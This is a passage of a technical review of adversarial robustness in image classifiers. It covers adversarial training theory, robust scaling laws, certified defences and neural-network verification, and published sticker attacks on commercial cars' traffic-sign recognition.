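If two examples do not affect each other and their clocks read 1 and 2, their remaining errors are 37% and 14% of their starting values, so the attack has changed what the network has learned. When the clocks read 10 and 20, both errors are below 0.01% and the difference is negligible. In the limit of long training, adversarial training therefore produces the same network as ordinary training. Early stopping helps because it ends training while the differences between the clocks still affect the network.

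Fu and Wang's model of the attack makes this outcome more likely. Their attacker starts at the training example itself and follows the gradient of the squared error, with no fixed budget. Once the network fits the example exactly, that gradient is zero and the attacker cannot move. PGD starts at a random nearby point, so it can still find errors after the network fits the original image. The theory describes one way robustness could fade, but real adversarial training need not lose all of it. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy was still 48.6% at the end, while ordinary training leaves almost none.

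Fu and Wang tested the idea by choosing the clock times directly to minimise the robust error on held-out images. With 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, an infinitely wide five-layer network built this way had 21.90% robust accuracy, compared with 4.74% for its ordinarily trained counterpart. A finite network of the same depth reached 21.05% with standard adversarial training. The clock times seem to capture much of what adversarial training contributes in networks of this kind, although all these networks are weak by current standards.

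*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a network is wide enough, adversarial training at some point brings its loss on perturbed training examples close to the lowest achievable with weights near their starting values. The result holds for any attack used in training, but the guarantee covers only that attack.

A "wide enough" network is far wider than those used in practice. For a network with H layers and an allowed excess loss of κ, the required width grows at least as fast as H¹⁶/κ⁷. Ignoring constants, a three-layer network with κ = 0.1 needs about 430 trillion units per layer, and halving κ multiplies that by 128. Gao and colleagues also show that the best achievable loss is close to zero, but their proof of this requires a width exponential in the number of input values. A later analysis, *Over-parameterized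 Adversarial Training* (2020), avoids this exponential growth.

The results of Gao and colleagues and of Fu and Wang concern different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. Gao and colleagues bound the loss on training examples at the best point in the run. Fu and Wang describe the function that the network approaches after a very long run, which determines its accuracy on new images. Rice and colleagues observed both a robust training loss near zero and falling robust test accuracy in the same setting.

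Gao and colleagues also proved that fitting training data robustly takes more capacity, measured by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points to which a class of models can assign every possible pattern of labels. A class that can fit any n examples needs a VC dimension of only about n, but one that can fit them robustly needs at least about nd. Robustness again raises the requirement by a factor of d, although here robustness means correct answers around each example instead of a small Lipschitz constant.

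In principle, a network can overfit and still be robust. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct infinitely many networks that fit perturbed training data almost perfectly and are robust on new data. They assume clean data, a small perturbation budget and well-separated classes. CIFAR-10 looks well separated, since images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual budget. If the true function is smooth enough, the networks need only slightly more parameters than there are training examples. But the paper constructs these networks directly, and training may well find different ones.

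### Fixed data and fresh data

The experiments and theorems in which size or long training does harm all use a fixed set of training examples. Results differ when every step uses fresh examples. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses linear and similar models trained on each example only once. For linear regression, the attack acts like a penalty on the squared length of the coefficients, and the penalty does not fade. If training converges, it reaches the solution of ordinary regression with such a penalty added.

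Sabelli also keeps the attacker's budget fixed throughout, which may contribute, along with fresh data, to the contrast with Fu and Wang. Large coefficients still increase the adversarial loss even when a model fits every clean example.

Wu and colleagues also found that larger networks did better than smaller ones when trained with extra images. When they added 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10, doubling the width of a WideResNet-28-10 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.02% to 61.84%.

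### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They generated seven collections of images of different quality and used 5 to 100 million images in each run, covering 233 combinations of network and dataset. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so it had little chance to memorise its training set.

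They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance F, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their collections ranged from 35.54 (poor) to 1.65. For N parameters and D training images, they fitted the robust test loss with

L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + F)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + F)ᵉ.

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the number of images grows. The third depends on neither and sets a floor on the loss, which is 0.48 with perfect images and 0.56 with images at F = 1.76. Better images therefore reduce a part of the loss that more images cannot. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs on their best images and the two quality exponents to three other collections. The formula then predicted the results on two held-out collections, but it fitted the poorest images badly, and they needed a more complicated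 formula to include those images.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model. The multiple is larger because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the image and every update includes ten attack steps.

The formula shows how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and images. The best split depended on image quality. With the poorest images, the best use of 100 times as much compute was a network 29 times as large and 3.5 times as many images. With good images, one estimation method gave factors of 13 for network size and 7 for images, and the fitted formula gave 9 and 11. Size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate when the images are good, as they should for language models.

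By this measure, earlier record-setting networks were too large for their data. The previous best network had 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also needs less compute to run, which matters in a vehicle or a medical device. A network half as large as the formula recommends needs only about 10% more training compute to match the recommended one.

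Long-range predictions put the limit of robust accuracy near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their record network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is only a rough indication. The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by more than nine orders of magnitude. Near a plateau, a small error in the floor also changes the required compute enormously, and the more complicated formula puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48. All eight networks share one architecture and training recipe, and a vision transformer has since beaten their record. It is safer to conclude only that scaling up this recipe by any feasible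 amount will not solve the problem.

### Perturbed images that no longer fit their labels

The floor in the formula could reflect a weakness of the networks or of the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled their best network. Average accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than on the same images without the perturbation. Assuming the three people would have correctly classified every image the network did, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

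The people failed because the attack had changed what some images showed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of another class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, nobody could clearly make out the object.

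This problem arises mostly because networks have become more robust. An attacker can fool an ordinarily trained network with a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. Such patterns don't fool a robust network, so the attacker often has to draw something that resembles the wrong class. This is possible within the 8/255 perturbation limit because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across.

A network can therefore get a perfect score on the benchmark only by giving some images labels that no longer describe them. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Invalid images account for only about a quarter of the network's failures under attack. The other 1,902 failures, about a fifth of the test set, are on images that people can generally recognise.

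The corrected figures have their own weaknesses. All three people belonged to the research team. They looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing those images could only raise its score. The perturbations also targeted the network rather than the people, and an attack on another network would produce different invalid images. The close match between the human average and the predicted plateau may be partly luck. A fair benchmark would need either people to check the perturbed images for each new network or an attack that keeps the object recognisable.

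### Whether robust networks see categories as people do

If attacks on robust networks can also mislead people, these networks may categorise images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. The researchers searched for image generator inputs that produced pictures two of the classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of 1,008 pictures.

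Each classifier agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of choices, about the same as guessing. The majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' near-50% agreement follows partly from the design. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, and the average over all four has to be 50%. No classifier matched people much better than the rest, although the design allowed for that.

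Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement was not significantly linked to parameter count or robust accuracy, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Adversarial training only requires a network to keep the same answer for images within a small distance of real photographs. Strange but recognisable pictures lie well outside that range, so a network could reach the 90% plateau in robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and still treat them quite differently from a person. Higher robust accuracy is therefore no substitute for testing how a network handles such inputs.

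### Language models

In language models, size alone is not a dependable defence either. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models without safety training were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. In adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples and often coped better with kinds of attack absent from their training, but each example took more compute. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained, though by less as models grew. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) measured the compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10%. For classifiers of film reviews, this grew less than proportionally with scale, with an exponent of about 0.35 (uncertainty range 0.15 to 0.54). In another task, no model of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack than the one used in the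 test. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that size made attacks that already took a lot of effort harder still, but gave little protection against those that took little effort. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can also help, but according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), only if its training has prepared it to use that time to follow its security rules.

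## Defences that come with a mathematical guarantee

The robust accuracy reported for an adversarially trained network depends on which attacks researchers have tried. A certificate avoids this dependence because it is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation of one input within a stated budget and norm, including perturbations that no known attack would find. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and that come with such a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

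A certificate for one photograph at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 does not cover a budget of 3/255, a slight rotation or any other photograph. Within its budget, it guarantees that the network's answer will not change, but that answer may be wrong. A network that labels everything "cat" has a valid certificate for every image at any budget, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 10%. Such errors can be found on a test set by checking the labels, but a car in traffic has no labels to check against. A certificate there shows only that an attacker with the stated budget could not have changed the answer.

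### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that comes with certificates. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original (base) classifier on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. If the base classifier gives the majority class with probability p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

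R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. Among all base classifiers that give the majority class with probability p before the move, the one whose probability falls furthest has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.61 at worst, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 0.50, where the class loses its majority. Because a base classifier could behave this way, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

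The argument makes no assumption about the base classifier, so it works for a network of any size. But the guarantee is much weaker when measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by t gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length t√3,072, so a radius of 0.64 covers such changes only up to t ≈ 0.0116, or about 3/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, and at σ = 0.5 the base classifier would have to give the same answer on 99.975% of the noisy copies. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.64 covers a change to every value of less than half a step on the 8-bit scale.

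Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours. Using fewer copies lowers the largest certifiable radius, even when every copy gets the same answer. At σ = 0.5, that radius is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000.

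Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) object in *LipNeXt* that a certificate with a 0.1% chance of being false is unsuitable where security must be absolute. But with 100,000 copies, lowering that chance to one in a million only reduces the largest certifiable radius from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level. Computing time is a more serious obstacle for a system that must react quickly. An operator can skip the certificate and predict with only 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. However, the smoothed classifier then abstained on 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by pushing an input towards a tie.

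More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, using classifiers with clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. Later methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model and then apply a large pretrained classifier. The proof treats the denoiser as part of the base classifier, so a bad denoiser lowers p but does not invalidate the certificate.

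Denoising does not fully reverse the effects of the added noise. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.6% on ordinary photographs to 70%, 60% and 48% at three noise levels. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of the loss to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the added noise. Training the classifier to be robust to those errors raised certified ℓ2 accuracy above the previous best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

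### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bounds need no random sampling. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and an attacker who may change each by up to 0.1. The hidden layer has two ReLU units, which receive

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂,

and the score gap of the correct class is

g = ReLU(z₂) − 2 ReLU(z₁) − 0.4.

Without a perturbation, g is 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the answer is correct. To bound g under attack, carry the range of possible values through the network:

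1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. z₁ therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and z₂ between 0.9 and 1.3.
3. ReLU(z₁) lies between 0 and 0.3, while ReLU(z₂) keeps the range of z₂.
4. g is at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

A positive result would have certified that this input is safe, but the negative result is inconclusive because step 4 combines the smallest z₂, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the largest z₁, which requires x₁ = 0.7. The true minimum of g is 0.1, so the input is safe. Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, but in a deep network the overestimates build up from layer to layer.

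### Branch and bound

The network in the example has only one source of difficulty. z₂ is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing, but z₁ can fall on either side of zero. Verifiers call such a unit unstable, and they can remove the difficulty by treating the two sides separately:

- If z₁ ≥ 0, then g = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.4, which is at least −0.7 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.1.
- If z₁ < 0, then g = x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.5.

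Both bounds are positive, so the input has a certificate. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes branch and bound, which applies the same idea to a whole network. The verifier computes a lower bound on the score gap. If the bound is negative, the verifier splits an unstable ReLU into two cases and bounds each one. It discards cases with positive bounds and splits the rest further. The search ends with a proof, a real counterexample or a timeout. Such a verifier is called complete because, given unlimited time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

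The verifier α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It replaces intervals with straight lines that lie above and below each unstable ReLU. In the example, ReLU(z₁) never exceeds 0.75z₁ + 0.075 when z₁ is between −0.1 and 0.3. Replacing ReLU(z₁) with that line gives g ≥ 0.1 without any split.

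The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the verifier adjusts these slopes (the α) by gradient steps to raise the bound. A second set of adjustable numbers (the β) makes the bound account for the splits already made. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the bound is valid for every β of zero or more, so a poor choice can only weaken the certificate. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

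### Why size makes verification expensive

A network with k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ cases to check. Twenty units give about a million and sixty give about 10¹⁸, which is why *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these case splits as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks. Existing complete verifiers take exponentially long in the worst case. Tight bounds avoid most of the splits, but a larger network usually has more units to split. Bounds also become looser with depth, so some stable units appear unstable.

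Verification's best-known success involves very small networks. A prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, used 45 networks to choose turn advisories. Each had five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check these networks, which were ten times the size of those earlier methods could handle. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

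In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. These properties cover whole regions of the input space, which makes them much more useful to an aircraft designer than guarantees for a small ball around one input. Verifying such regions is practical mainly because the networks have only five inputs. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, contributed somewhat larger networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, that estimate how long a component will last. Seven verifiers settled all 62 questions about these networks.

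The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGGNet-16's properties, which covered changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. So a large parameter count does not rule out a proof. But 18 proofs are far too few to estimate certified accuracy, and an attack on a single pixel probably leaves most of the network's units stable.

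Results for much smaller networks were worse. Verifiers were given 45 properties to check on three traffic-sign classifiers, each about a hundredth the size of VGGNet-16. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and no verifier proved any of them. Another set of properties concerned slight camera movements, which are a more realistic threat to a robot than changes to individual pixels. The best verifiers proved 93 of these 100 properties, but the movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the vibration of a real camera.

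Ladner and colleagues also report a direct comparison of two widths of the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7. Its developers had trained both versions for easy verification on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

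The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, because verification timed out on some images before determining whether the network was robust on them. Verification took nearly 400 hours of computing on those images alone. The extra width may therefore have made this network both more robust and harder to certify.

A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the software that produced it. Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. α,β-CROWN had one such error, on a set of questions designed to hide counterexamples from ordinary attacks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding agent build it in two months. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results,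 so a proof can fail for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Training for provability

Adversarial training makes networks robust but does not make them easy to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. The network reached 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could not certify any of the first 500 test images. At 2/255, a similar network reached 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 1.2% certified accuracy.

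Certified training puts the bounds into the training loss. PGD finds one bad perturbation, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case. Interval bounds give an upper bound, and lowering that bound pushes the network towards weights for which a proof is easy. Surprisingly, interval bounds work better in training than tighter ones, apparently because they change more smoothly as the weights change. Relying on them alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so recent methods mix the two losses:

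α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under PGD).

This α is a fixed weight chosen by the developer and is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only over a small box around the perturbation that PGD found.

De Palma also trained the certified network to imitate the internal features of the adversarially trained one. At 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about a point and certified accuracy barely changed.

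Progress at the 8/255 budget has largely stopped. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods with the same automatic search. They found that plain interval training, which dates from 2018, was still among the best choices at 8/255 when clean accuracy matters most. They also confirmed that published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly use the test set to choose their training settings. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were always worse. With a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the networks for two of the methods at 2/255 took 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours and led to the same conclusions.

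### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

The safe-radius formula g(x)/L gives a certificate from a single run of the network, but for an ordinary network the layer-by-layer bound on L is too large to be useful. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this problem because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers it has. The difference between two class scores then has a constant of at most √2, so a score gap of 0.2 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, or 36/255.

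The usual way to constrain a layer is to make its weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. An ordinary training step would make the matrix no longer orthogonal. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' network, each step instead multiplies the matrix by a close approximation of a rotation, computed with a few matrix multiplications. Once per pass through the data, they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

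An image network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel in each direction instead of using convolutions. Its non-linear step takes the absolute value of some channels, which never increases a distance.

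LipNeXt benefits from extra size more than earlier networks of this type, which gained little. When Hu and colleagues varied its width on 400 ImageNet classes with an ℓ2 budget of 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth helped less, with certified accuracy rising from 22.4% at 8 layers to 26.2% at 32 and only 26.8% at 128. On all thousand classes, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4%.

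CIFAR-10 has too few photographs for size to help at every budget. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes there, adding synthetic images for some of them:

| Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

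The larger network did worse than the smaller one at the larger budget when trained without synthetic images, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding the images made it do better at both budgets. Adversarial training shows the same pattern, but here a weak attack can't explain it, because every figure is proved. The results are also broadly consistent with the law of robustness.

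### Certified and measured accuracy compared

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is well below what adversarially trained networks achieve under attack:

| Norm and budget | Certified | Clean accuracy of the certified network | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | At least 74.97% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.49% | 57.19% | 74.97% |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% | At least 71.6% |

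The "at least" figures come from tests at larger budgets, 8/255 for Wu and colleagues' vision transformer and 128/255 for a network that Rice and colleagues trained in 2020. The two ℓ∞ certified figures are for CNN-7. According to De Palma, Lipschitz-constrained networks do better at 8/255 than ReLU networks of this kind, and SortNet is the best of them.

The gap of almost 40 points at 8/255 has several causes, and loose proofs account for the least of it. De Palma's certified network had 35.05% certified accuracy and 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a perfect verifier could have added only about one point. The adversarially trained CNN-7 scored five points higher under attack, which is roughly the accuracy lost by training for provability. The remaining 33 points separate CNN-7 from much larger networks trained with millions of synthetic images. Developers cannot simply certify those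 networks after training, since verification already fails on an adversarially trained CNN-7.

Certificates for ImageNet are weaker still. LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Its certified accuracy falls to 22.4% at a budget of 1, well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with randomised smoothing in 2019. Getting a certain guarantee quickly therefore still means giving up a good deal of accuracy. In the ℓ∞ norm, De Palma certified 14.12% of ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels at a budget of 1/255, while an adversarially trained network of the same type classified 25.34% correctly under AutoAttack.

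None of these ImageNet certificates covers the benchmark budget of 4/255, at which the best adversarially trained network keeps about 71% accuracy. On a full-size photograph, that budget allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1. An ℓ2 certificate of 1 does not cover even a change of 1/255 to every value.

### Pruning and compression

Verifying a large network takes a lot of computation, so one option is to prune it first, deleting the weights or units that contribute least, and verify what remains. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, added pruning to the training process and found that it made networks easier to verify, but only for some combinations of pruning method and verifier. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) reports that pruning generally raised certified accuracy. Pruning removes unstable units,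 which tightens the bounds and leaves fewer cases to split, and a method that targeted these units did better than ordinary pruning.

Verification effort depends more on the number of unstable units than on the number of parameters. Researchers at George Mason University showed this with ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable units to a network without changing the function it computes. In the 2026 competition, the two best verifiers still solved all 120 problems in the set built with it, but the third-placed one solved only 78%. Pruning a billion weights that feed stable units would therefore save much less effort than the change in file size suggests.

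These studies do not show that pruning can make the largest robust networks verifiable. Even when it works, the certificate applies only to the pruned network, which can give different answers from the original. A manufacturer would have to install the pruned version and accept its clean accuracy. De Palma's method has the same limitation and does not make the network smaller. At 2/255, the network that learned from an adversarially trained one was certifiable on 64.4% of the first 500 test images, compared with 1.2% for the adversarially trained network, but its clean accuracy was nearly seven points lower.

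## Attacks on deployed systems in the physical world

An attacker targeting a passing car usually has to change the scene the camera records, using a sticker, poster or projector. A change of 8/255 to each pixel would mostly be lost among printing errors and camera noise, and the same sign covers far fewer pixels at 50 metres than at 5. But the attacker can make large, visible changes to any object within reach, so a robust accuracy or a certificate at 8/255 does not apply. The network is also only one part of the system, which may combine the network's output with earlier frames, other sensors and fixed rules before braking or steering.

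### Patterns that survive distance, angle and light

A physical pattern has to work in most of the views that the camera might get. The usual method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues also used against randomised defences. The attacker simulates many views of a pattern p and solves

maximise over p the average over t of J(t(p)).

Each t is a random combination of conditions such as size, rotation and brightness, and J measures how far the network's output moves towards the attacker's goal. A pattern that always works at one distance and never at nine others succeeds 10% of the time on average, so the search ranks it below one that works 60% of the time at all ten.

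In the best-known early example, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their research classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. But the classifier only had to name the sign, whereas a car's system must first find the sign in the scene and then select a response.

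### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition software, so an outsider would have to compute an adversarial pattern on a public model and hope that it transfers to the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how often this works on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States, and drove them past signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the empty roof of a parking structure.

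The attacks used stickers designed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues reproduced three published methods, RP₂, SIB and FTE, and used each to compute attacks on two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so the six attacks gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The team ran each combination three times.

The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and neither attack could hide a speed limit sign from it. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the designers of the three methods had reported an average of 51.6% in their own transfer tests. The published rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had the highest published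 rate, 89.8%, and its designers had reported fooling a commercial car of an unnamed model. RP₂, with a published rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination reliably. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 63% after three failures in a row, or as low as 37% after three successes. The evidence for the low overall rate is much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test.

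### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Many cars keep a detected sign in memory, which Wang and colleagues think is a major reason for the attacks' low success rate. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

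To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because one good look is enough for the car to remember the sign. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. Divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the chance that the attack works in period i. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of success as

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ for hiding a sign, and

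1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ) for faking one.

With five periods and a 50% chance of success in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%. Earlier studies usually averaged success over individual camera frames, which would give 50% for both, overstating hiding and understating faking by about 47 percentage points each.

Wang and colleagues then printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors at up to 30 metres against the detectors they were designed for, and applied the formula:

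| Method | Average success over distance | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ worked almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10.0% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would notice the sign. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that fakes them. Against the detector it was designed for, the hiding version had about three times the average success of the faking version. When memory was included, faking did better than hiding, with 87.6% compared with 45.1%. On six other detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding.

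The formula treats the periods as independent, but a sign looks much the same from one second to the next. If an attack either worked throughout the approach or failed throughout, memory would make no difference. The true gap between hiding and faking is therefore probably smaller than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the evidence that faking is easier comes from the formula and from tests on research models.

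Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it withstood every attack and the car that was fooled twice has it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. If a sign becomes readable at 40 metres, a car has about 18 seconds to see it at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. By the same formula, an attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would hide the sign in 15% of the slow approaches and 73% of the fast ones. The results do not show, then, that the same cars would be as safe at normal road speeds.

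A fake sign that fools the car also does more harm if the car remembers signs, because the car keeps responding to the fake until it has passed that spot. Wang and colleagues say the consequences could include unexpected emergency braking. They reported their results to the manufacturers and did not reveal which car was vulnerable.

### False distances from repeating patterns

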